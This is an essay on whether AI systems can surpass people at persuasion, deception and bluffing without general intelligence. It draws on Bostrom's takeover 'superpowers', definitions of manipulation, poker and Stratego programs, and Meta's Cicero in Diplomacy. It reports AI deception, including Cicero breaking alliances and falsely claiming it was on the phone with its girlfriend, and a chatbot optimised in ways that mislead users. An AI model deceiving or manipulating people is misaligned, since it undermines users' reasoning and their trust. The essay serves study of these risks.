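# Persuasion, deception and market power in AI systems without general intelligence

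## The claim that influence can outrun general intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they perform a task and in how many tasks they can perform. A chess program can beat every living player and be useless for everything else. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. Researchers call a system that has it artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they disagree about the details and about whether any such system exists yet. For more than a decade, people who study the risks of AI have discussed the claim that an AI system could surpass people at persuasion, deception, trading or strategic play while still lacking general intelligence and perhaps consciousness.

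If AI systems become skilled at influencing people only when they gain general intelligence, then governments and companies that watch for general intelligence are also watching for dangerous influence. But if that skill can develop earlier, they may miss it.

### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a precursor of the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control and win support. Bostrom expected AI systems to have very uneven skills, and thought that strength in one area could produce strength in another, so an AI good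 enough at AI research might build its own social skills. However, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, and an experiment with a few thousand volunteers cannot test that.

Readers of the guide argued in the comments about whether a single narrow ability could give an AI system's owners dangerous leverage, using trading as the example. One suggested that a system that could only place buy and sell orders could still gather a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance by one actor. The second reader did not dispute that a narrow system might become that good at trading, but disagreed about how people would react. Much of the later argument over persuasion is also about how people would react.

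By 2020, online discussions of AI risk included a more modest version of the claim. It concerned tools that already existed in weak form, such as software for testing political messages, feeds that select what people read, and chatbots, along with "coaches" that would follow a conversation and advise the user what to say next. None of these obviously requires general intelligence. On this view, the tools and the defenses against them would both improve gradually, but even a small lead for the tools could matter, because a society that reasons slightly worse is also less able to notice its other problems, including AI. People could lose their influence over the future across several years, without general intelligence or a sudden machine takeover.

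The best-known statement of this claim comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In a post of 25 October 2023, he predicted that AI would become "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and warned of "very strange outcomes" (reproduced in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

Taken literally, Altman's prediction is weaker than it sounds, because he predicted only that superhuman persuasion would come before *superhuman* general intelligence. The prediction would come true if a machine with roughly human general intelligence out-argued everybody, or if a program as narrow as a chess engine did. Only the narrow program would show that influence doesn't require general intelligence. Two years later, Altman discussed the subject with the economist Tyler Cowen. According to the summary in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on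 Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman was now more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

### Narrow and general systems

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known by the rest of its title, "Levels of AGI", separate two things that ordinary talk of intelligence runs together. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks over which it reaches a given level. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Crossing performance with generality gives a grid, which they filled with examples as of 2023:

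| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on some tasks | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; image generators | None |
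| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against copies of itself, is a very clear example of superhuman ability without general intelligence, because it plays better than any human but can play only those three games.

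Chatbots are harder to place. They run on language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, and Morris and colleagues put these models in the grid twice. They rated the chatbots of 2023, as whole systems, "Emerging AGI", meaning general but weak. They also put the same kind of model one level higher in the narrow column for a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code. Both ratings can hold because a general rating describes the minimum level that a system reaches on most tasks, and the system may do far better on some of them.

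OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

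That is plenty to put Astra in the general column, but its row, the performance level, is harder to determine. A benchmark score is not a percentile of skilled adults, and Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. "Competent AGI", with superhuman ability at some tasks, seems a natural guess for a chatbot of late 2026. It remains a guess because, as AGI Society points out, there is no generally accepted test of AGI.

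Two columns are also rather few for classifying generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, instead proposes graded levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the original grid makes generality binary. The criticism has some force here, because a program that plays one board game and also negotiates about it in English is narrow, but surely less narrow than Stockfish.

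*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the single rating with a profile across ten mental faculties. One is social cognition, the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately. On such a profile, early superhuman influence might appear as a much higher score in social cognition than in other faculties, where scores would be middling. This assumes that persuasion depends on social cognition, which is not obvious. Nobody can draw that profile with confidence yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of social cognition, attention, learning and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

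Some would deny that a system could win arguments in open conversation and stay narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *Scientific American* in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, suggests that language is "AGI-complete", because a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict text well, and broad ability comes with that knowledge. If so, the evidence for narrow influence would have to come from systems that bluff, set prices or rank content, and mostly do not talk. His argument depends on machines being different from people, who can lose language through brain damage and still play chess. Not everyone accepts that current models are general enough, either. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading.

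*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the middle position that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start. If that is right, Altman's prediction is fairly unsurprising for broad models, because some abilities were always going to pass the human level before the rest, and persuasion was one candidate among many. The claim about narrow systems is bolder, and a chatbot's success does little to support it.

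### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Rational persuasion does this with reasons that the person can inspect. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, and deception causes a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver's goal. The categories overlap. A false statistic in a careful argument deceives while looking like rational persuasion, and a true remark can manipulate if the speaker saves it until the listener is too tired to think. Influence with a good purpose can still be manipulative. University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, on persuading people to change bad habits and eat better. One can do that by explaining the evidence or by preying on shame.

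Market power is different again. A pricing program that learns to keep prices high may take money from customers without changing a single belief.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as taking place whenever an AI system changes what its users believe. Persuasion between people usually requires intention, the paper notes, but its definition for machines does not. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether LaMDA, a language model for conversation, used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, although Google had never intended this and leading philosophers of mind doubt that such systems are conscious.

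Whether LaMDA *deceived* or *manipulated* Lemoine depends on which account of those terms one accepts. Accounts based on intent require a manipulator to aim at the influence, so LaMDA didn't deceive or manipulate him unless it had aims, and neither did Google. This fits how people assign blame, since someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith is not a liar. But the verdict then depends on whether LaMDA had aims, which nobody knows how to determine from a neural network. Such accounts also favor a company that tells its software to maximize a harmless-sounding number and never checks how the software does it.

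Functional accounts depend instead on why the behavior exists. A hoverfly has a wasp's stripes because they fool birds, and one can call that deception without supposing that the fly has a plan. The equivalent in a machine is training that preserves certain outputs because of their effect on people. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose designers explicitly optimized it for the number of conversational turns per session. It reached 23, against an average of nine in text conversations between people, according to the company's own study. Its chief executive has said that users commonly suspect a real person is behind the replies. If that suspicion keeps people talking, and the optimization favors whatever keeps people talking, then Xiaoice deceives on the functional account even though nobody planned the deception. LaMDA probably does not, since there is no sign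 that its training rewarded it for seeming sentient. The drawback of the functional account is its breadth. A website that uses an orange button because orange gets more clicks would seem to count as a manipulator too.

Other accounts treat influence as manipulative when it is indifferent to the target's reasoning, meaning that it does not depend on the quality of the reasons given. On these accounts, a system that would give a good argument or a bad one, whichever worked, manipulates even when the good argument works. This closely describes a chatbot rewarded only for changing minds, and arguably LaMDA too. But a fire alarm is equally insensitive to anyone's reasoning, and nobody feels manipulated by it. These accounts presumably need another condition, such as that the system presents itself as offering reasons.

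This dispute about intent matters less than it may seem for measuring what a system can do. Experimenters cannot measure intent, but they can count how many people changed their minds and check whether what the system told them was true. Intent matters more when a court or regulator has to decide whom to hold responsible.

### Why consciousness is a separate question

Having an aim is different from having experiences, so insisting on intent does not commit anyone to a claim about consciousness. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI. They define AGI by what a system can do, whatever the process behind it, and point out that scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. They also agree with the computing pioneer Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. LaMDA convinced Lemoine that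 it was sentient, but its success in doing so was not evidence of sentience.

If manipulation required a mind, a mindless system could not manipulate anyone, by definition, but it could still change people's opinions just as much. That effect would need a new name, and responsibility for it would rest entirely with whoever built and deployed the system, which may be where it belongs in any case. The definition would therefore be no reason for reassurance about the system's abilities. Nor would a large shift in opinion show that the system had a mind.

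### Two opposed expectations

According to one group of arguments, AI systems should become superhuman at influencing people before they reach general intelligence, because influence is a bounded skill that a machine can learn from feedback. A salesperson has a limited number of conversations in a career and only half-remembers most of them, whereas a company with a popular chatbot has records of millions, including some in which a user states an opinion, hears the other side and gives in. A system could use these records to refine, by trial and error, strategies that are too intricate for any person to refine. It would not need broader abilities, such as running a laboratory or designing a bridge.

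One reason to expect the opposite is that feedback on persuasion is hard to get. A program can attempt a huge number of proofs and have a computer check each one, but testing whether a message changes minds requires people. Language models learn about people mostly from what people have written, which may teach a model to predict people without teaching it to persuade them. Developers could let models practice on other models, but what persuades a model might not persuade a person, and hiring enough people would be very expensive. Another reason is evolutionary. Persuading others has presumably helped humans survive and reproduce for a very long time, while proving theorems has not. People should therefore be near the limit of what is possible in persuasion but far from it in mathematics, so machines should excel first at tasks with checkable answers.

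The evolutionary argument seems the weaker of the two. Selection would have improved people's resistance to persuasion as well as their skill at it, and it did so for face-to-face dealings, long before anyone typed messages to a machine trained on much of the internet. The argument from the cost of human feedback is better, but it assumes that a system must practice on people to influence them. Perhaps social skill comes with general ability, or perhaps a system with rather poor social skills can still persuade because it knows more than its opponent and writes faster. In either case, the shortage of human feedback matters little, and a persuasive chatbot is a bad example of a narrow skill.

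It is not yet clear whether AI's influence can grow faster than its general intelligence. AI did advance quickly in mathematics, as Astra's FrontierMath score suggests. But Tadepalli concludes that although chatbots already out-persuade experts in studies, there is no evidence of this in actual politics. Tadepalli regards persuasion as a rare "fuzzy" task for which test results can be compared with the real world.

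### Three questions for every case

"AI beats people at persuasion" can describe very different findings, so it helps to ask the same things each time.

Whether a system's influence supports this claim depends on how narrow the system is. A poker program that out-bluffs professionals is evidence of what narrow ability can achieve, but a chatbot that out-argues them may be better evidence of what broad ability can achieve, since extra training in persuasion does not make a broad model narrow.

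Whether a system counts as "superhuman" depends on which people it is compared with. A workable definition is that it is reliably better than the best people tested, on a stated task and under stated conditions. This bar is far lower than Bostrom's, which is the rest of civilization combined, and lower than that of Morris and colleagues, who require a system to outperform everyone. For measuring general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That makes sense for their purpose, but beating such a sample at persuasion would not make a system superhuman at it. The test conditions also matter, because a canvasser who is very persuasive in person may be only average when typing.

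A system can come out ahead because it calculates odds more accurately, reacts sooner or never gets tired. Its opponents can then lose a great deal of money without changing their minds about anything, so its winnings don't necessarily show that it has gained influence.

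## Poker and Stratego programs that bluff better than people

Poker and Stratego, unlike chess, are games of hidden information. Each poker player holds cards that the others can't see, and in Stratego, a board game for two, each side hides the ranks of its 40 pieces until they fight. Misleading the opponent is part of playing such games well, and since 2017, programs have beaten leading professionals and champions at them. These programs are all narrow systems that can't hold a conversation and need new training before they can play a different game.

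A chess program can look for the best move in a position and play it every time. In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and a player who bet only strong hands would soon find that nobody called. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the poker program Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, point out that the value of an action in poker depends on how often the player takes it. A strategy of never bluffing can't compete, and neither can one of always bluffing.

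### Why one bet in three should be a bluff

In a simple example of the last bet in a poker hand, the pot holds 100 chips, and one player can bet another 100 or check, which means betting nothing. That player has either the best possible hand or a worthless one. The opponent has a hand in between and doesn't know which of the two the bettor has. After a bet, the opponent can fold, which gives the bettor the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the better hand wins all 300 chips.

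Suppose a share *x* of the bets are bluffs. A call wins 200 chips against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 100 against the best hand, so it earns 200*x* − 100(1 − *x*) on average. Folding earns zero. If *x* is above one third, the opponent profits by always calling, and if it is below one third, the opponent does better by always folding. At exactly one third, calling and folding both earn zero on average. For a pot *P* and a bet *B*, the same calculation gives *x* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

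The opponent's best calling rate follows in the same way. A bluff wins the pot of 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls. If *c* is the probability of a call, a bluff earns 100(1 − *c*) − 100*c* on average, which is zero when *c* is one half. In general, for a pot *P* and a bet *B*, *c* = *P*/(*P* + *B*). If the opponent called less often, it would be profitable to bluff with every worthless hand.

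At these rates the bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, but they make strong hands more profitable. If the bettor never bluffed, the opponent would fold to every bet, and a strong hand would win only the 100 chips in the pot. With bluffs, the opponent calls half the time, and a strong hand wins 150 on average. If strong and worthless hands are equally common, the bettor should bet all the strong ones and half the worthless ones, which raises average winnings from 50 chips a hand to 75.

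Neither formula includes any information about the opponent, such as skill or temperament. The bettor could even announce the bluffing rate in advance without losing anything, as long as the opponent can't tell which bets are bluffs.

Together the two rates form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, a player using an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in each position. The player profits when opponents make mistakes, without trying to identify those mistakes.

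### How a program finds the frequencies

A full game of poker is far too complicated for a formula like this. In heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, the game that Libratus played, there are about 10^161 decision points. The standard method for approximating an equilibrium in poker is counterfactual regret minimization, which works roughly as follows:

1. The program starts by choosing its actions at random, and plays a hand against a copy of itself.
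2. It returns to each decision that one of the two players made and calculates what every other available action would have earned. It can do this because it knows both strategies.
3. For each action, it takes the amount that the action would have earned, subtracts the average that the current strategy earns at that point, and adds the difference to a running total. This total is the action's "regret".
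4. The next time it reaches that decision, it chooses among the actions in proportion to their positive regret and ignores those whose regret is negative.
5. It switches to the other player and repeats the process over a very large number of hands.

Suppose folding would earn 0, calling 60 and raising 90, and the program picks each a third of the time. Its average is 50, so the regrets are −50, 10 and 40. On the next pass it never folds, calls 20% of the time and raises 80%. The opposing copy then adjusts to the more frequent raising, which changes the regrets again.

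The strategy on any single pass may be poor, and the two copies can cycle through strategies, as when paper replaces rock and scissors then replaces paper. But their *average* strategies over all the passes settle down. Total regret grows at most with the square root of the number of passes, so regret per pass shrinks toward zero. Once it is close to zero for both copies, the first could not have earned much more with any fixed strategy against the second's average play, and the second could not have held the first to much less. In a zero-sum game, these limits bound the same quantity from above and below, so each average strategy guarantees nearly the best result that any strategy can, and the pair is an approximate equilibrium.

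### Libratus

Even this method can't cover 10^161 decision points, so Brown and Sandholm first solved a simplified game. They treated a bet of $101 like a bet of $100 and, for the last betting round, grouped 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million classes. This gave them a rough strategy for the whole game, which they call the blueprint. During a match, Libratus followed the blueprint early in each hand and then calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached.

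The kind of search that chess programs use would fail here. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). A program that looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will choose evenly among the three options calculates the same expected payoff for every move, so it has no reason not to play rock every time. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper. Libratus avoided this problem by modeling an opponent who could choose, for each possible hand, between playing on and taking the payoff that the blueprint predicted for that hand. A new strategy that the opponent could exploit would make playing on more attractive, so the calculation steered away from such strategies.

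The search made a large difference. Without it, the blueprint lost to the previous best poker program by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15 (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). With search, Libratus beat the same program by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

In January 2017, four professionals who specialized in the two-player game played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. They split $200,000, mostly according to how well each did relative to the others. Libratus beat each of them individually and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand overall. If the hands were independent, the probability of a result like this by luck alone was about 0.0002. They weren't quite independent, because the professionals looked for weaknesses and Libratus calculated better responses overnight to the bet sizes they used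 most, but the margin was large enough that this hardly matters. Libratus needed a supercomputer, which made it hard to tell how much of its success came from the method and how much from the hardware.

### Pluribus and the missing guarantee

With six players, regret minimization is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and even a perfect equilibrium strategy may not be safe to play. In Brown and Sandholm's example, several people each pick a spot on a ring and try to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player calculates a different one, their spots probably won't be evenly spaced, and somebody will want to move. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because one player's strategy from any equilibrium combined with the other player's strategy from another is also an equilibrium.

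Brown and Sandholm therefore stopped aiming for an equilibrium and tried to build a program that beat professionals. Pluribus worked much like Libratus, but its search took less computation and looked only a few moves ahead. Its blueprint strategy took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server and cost about $144. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents' habits.

Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments with the poker program Pluribus. In the first, 13 professionals who had each won over $1 million at poker took turns playing against it, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. In the second, the famous players Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which could not communicate with one another. Pluribus came out ahead in both. TechSpot reports that it won a virtual $48,000 in the first experiment, or almost $5 a hand.

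According to Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with the university, poker professionals consider that a decisive margin. But the winnings amount to 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths even after a correction for lucky cards, so the true margin could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large. Pluribus was very probably better than the professionals it faced, but the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus, and there is no theorem to make up for that.

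### Stratego

Poker involves much less hidden information than Stratego. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways. The search methods behind Libratus become impractical at that scale.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego without search. It learned entirely through self-play, and its developers at DeepMind dealt with the circling problem by changing the rewards to penalize straying from a reference strategy. Once learning settled on a strategy, that strategy became the new reference and the process repeated. In theory, the successive strategies approach an equilibrium. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the games website Gravon and took third place in the site's rankings.

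*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to discount that result. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. DeepNash was an expert player but not a superhuman one. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked people who tried it.

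The evidence for Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, is much stronger. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has won more titles than anyone else, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks, was paid extra for each win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. If the games were independent, the chance of such a result between equal players would be below 0.0003. One opponent is a small sample, but Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

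It also beat three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage, a faster variant in which each side has eight pieces and bluffing matters more. Niemeijer did better at Barrage, winning 14 games, losing 31 and drawing 5 in the last series.

A university department can now afford to train a program to superhuman level at a game of hidden information. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, whereas Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost at least $3 million. One reason is that Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games, while DeepNash learned from 5.5 billion. A similar method worked for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players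 189–67 and 32–18.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos uses search, which requires it to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. A separate network makes the guesses. It learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it estimates which pieces a copy of Ataraxos would have if it had made the opponent's moves, and it has no information about Niemeijer's habits. The guesses help, but not enormously. Search raised the program's rating by about 120 points, and roughly half of that gain disappeared when Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned guesses with ones that assumed random play.

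### Language models at the poker table

Unlike these programs, chatbots can do a great many things, but they did poorly at poker in tests from 2025 and early 2026. Silver, in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, asked OpenAI's o3 model to narrate a simulated hand with eight players, and it got nearly everything wrong. Narrating a hand isn't the same as playing one, but *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that language models also lose to traditional poker algorithms. The models relied on rules of thumb, misunderstood facts about the game, and sometimes reasoned their way to one action and then took another. This last flaw would hurt them in poker because a player has to bluff unpredictably but at a particular rate, such as one time in three, and that takes a different skill from concluding that one should bluff sometimes.

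Most of the other tests set chatbots against one another. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a two-player hold'em tournament on Kaggle, the company's competition platform, with the final leaderboard due on 4 February. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* tested 17 models over 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and *Poker Arena* (2026) tested seven models over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. These contests can show which chatbot plays best, but they give little indication of how the winner would do against a professional or against Pluribus.

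Rankings based on few hands can mislead. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* summarizes a week-long contest in which nine models played 3,799 hands each. o3 won $36,691, about $3,000 more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000. Even after 10,000 hands, Pluribus's winnings were only about two standard errors above zero, so o3's narrow lead is probably due to chance, though Llama 4's much larger loss may well reflect a real difference in skill.

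Broad models may not stay weak at poker, and newer ones may already play much better. A chatbot could also write a program to play for it. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs and entered the programs in a tournament, which Claude 4 Sonnet's program won. Since good methods are public and Pluribus's blueprint cost $144, a chatbot that can write software may not need to understand bluffing well itself.

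Pluribus bluffed better than professionals but could do nothing except play poker, while chatbots that could discuss bluffing at length were poor at it.

### Whether a calculated bluff is deception

Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces hard to read. They reported that it used some familiar bluffs less often than people do, used others that people consider far too risky, and was uncannily good at luring opponents into moves that helped it. Nobody trained the program on human players, and its training rewarded only winning. Its bluffs survived because they helped it beat copies of itself, for the same reason that a third of the bets in the worked example should be bluffs. They therefore aren't evidence of the psychological insight we would credit to a person who played this way.

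The worked example is evidence against calling these programs superhuman deceivers, because bluffing against a perfect opponent is closer to keeping a secret than to telling a lie. An opponent who knows the correct bluffing rate believes that any given bet has a one-third chance of being a bluff, and this belief is true. The bluff still works because the opponent remains uncertain.

Human opponents are imperfect, and some clearly formed false beliefs. In one game on Gravon, DeepNash used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a strong enemy piece as though the Scout were its Marshal, the highest-ranking piece. The opponent attacked with a Spy, the only piece that can capture a Marshal by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might. Their caution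 is justified if deception requires intent. On the functional account, DeepNash did deceive its opponent, because training had preserved such moves for their effect on the other side.

It is harder to say how much better than people these programs are at bluffing in particular, because the matches measured results over whole games, which also reward accurate calculation and patience. Sokota and colleagues list long-term positional play and defense among the things Ataraxos does better than people. Counting successful bluffs wouldn't settle the question either, because a failed bluff can still help later by persuading the opponent to call a strong hand. It is therefore safer to say that the programs are better than people at games that require bluffing.

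### What the games provide

Regret minimization depends on working out what would have happened after a different choice. A poker program can calculate this exactly, because the rules are fixed and it controls both players. In a pay negotiation, someone who bluffs about a rival job offer never learns what honesty would have earned. The employer may phone the rival, or may give in and resent it for years, and there is no complete list of these possibilities or set rule for scoring them.

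Programs can also practice much faster than people. Ataraxos played all its training games in a simulator in one week. Two people playing without a break, at half an hour a game, would need more than 9,000 years to play as many.

Still, the most important advantage may be that the program can learn enough by playing against copies of itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that no copy can exploit is safe against everyone, so the program doesn't need to model how people think. This stops being true when the players' interests partly coincide. Sokota and colleagues also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints, but their program played with copies of itself. Two copies can score well using conventions that no human partner would recognize.

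Brown and Sandholm suggest that their methods could apply to negotiation, finance and cybersecurity, among other fields. Sokota and colleagues are more careful and limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". No such simulator exists for a person listening to an argument, so Cicero, a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, had to learn from records of human play as well as self-play.

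## Cicero: negotiating with people in the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each running a European power in the years before the First World War, compete for 34 "supply centers." A player who takes 18 wins outright. The game has no dice or hidden pieces, but players talk privately in pairs before each move, so nobody knows what the others have agreed. All players then submit their orders at the same time, and they are free to break their promises.

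Promises still matter because all units are equally strong, so an attack by one unit on another normally fails. But a unit can add its strength to another player's unit, and an attack by two against one succeeds. Players therefore need a neighbor's help to gain most of their ground, and they often lose ground when they trust the wrong neighbor.

Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy with people, in English. As in Hanabi, self-play alone may not prepare a program for human partners. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they had already run into this problem in the version without messages, where a program trained by self-play was superhuman in two-player games but did poorly in games with several people.

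Cicero is a narrow system, and its language model has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2022.

### From a message to a move

Meta's team had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, including 40,408 with messages, almost 13 million of them. Cicero uses what it learned from these games as follows:

1. A model trained to imitate people estimates, from the board and the conversation so far, how likely each player is to choose each possible set of moves.
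2. A planning algorithm called piKL corrects the estimates, on the assumption that players want good results but also tend to play as people usually do.
3. Cicero chooses the moves that do best against the ones it predicts. For the player it is writing to, it looks at the moves that player might plausibly make and selects those that would help Cicero most. The two sets of moves together are the "intent".
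4. The language model writes several candidate messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters discard candidates that are nonsensical, contradict the intent, or would probably leave Cicero worse off.

Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version when the turn ends.

piKL makes the correction in step 2 by predicting each action *a* with a probability proportional to *τ*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), where *τ*(*a*) is the probability the imitation model gives the action and *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to the player. The higher *λ* is, the more closely the prediction follows human habit. Suppose people in some position attack a neighbor 20% of the time, and attacking is worth one point more than keeping the peace. The predicted chance of an attack is then 22% with *λ* at 10, 40% with *λ* at 1, and 93% with *λ* at 0.25. Because the value of an attack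 depends on what everyone else does, piKL repeats the calculation for all sides and averages the results.

When a player promises peace, the imitation model predicts a higher probability of peace. The correction then lowers that probability if the player would profit from attacking. Cicero never classifies messages as lies or as honest.

The language model also had to learn to write messages that fit a plan, but the game records contain no plans. Meta's team trained another model to infer plans from conversations, using only turns in which a lie detector had classified the players as truthful, and used it to label the messages in the training data. Each label therefore described the moves that a message implied, even if its author was lying. When given Cicero's real plan instead of such a label, the language model tends to write messages that match that plan. Experts rated its unfiltered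 messages in 126 situations and found that 93% matched the plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how this works in a position where Cicero, as France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to leave. Cicero proposes ending it so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for France moving its fleet to the North Atlantic, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will really retreat. It withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero estimates about a 90% chance of an attack, sends the fleet against Edinburgh and leaves the armies in place. If England agrees but also demands that France's armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero still withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because the planner calculates that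 moving them would leave France too vulnerable.

### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 different people. The league scores each player in proportion to the square of the number of centers held at the end, so 12 centers are worth four times as much as 6. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points and its opponents 12.4%, where seven equal players would average 14.3% each. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

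This is a very good result but not a superhuman one, since another player in the league did better, and Bakhtin and colleagues claim only "human-level" play. The league's five-minute negotiation periods may also have helped Cicero, because people in a hurry make mistakes similar to its own, which included contradicting its plans and getting the position wrong.

The players did not know they were facing a program. The site tells users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told these players which games were involved. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explains that in earlier experiments without messages, some people had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. No message sent during the 40 games suggested that anyone had noticed. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but it did not spread.

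### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further and said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. In a different game, playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

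Cicero's design makes such cases unsurprising. Its messages were supposed to match its plan when sent, but the plan could change a minute later, and Cicero did not calculate how a broken promise would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, not from the planner, so a promise about next year might never have matched anything Cicero was going to do. In a test on about a thousand messages, its filter caught only 65% of contradictions.

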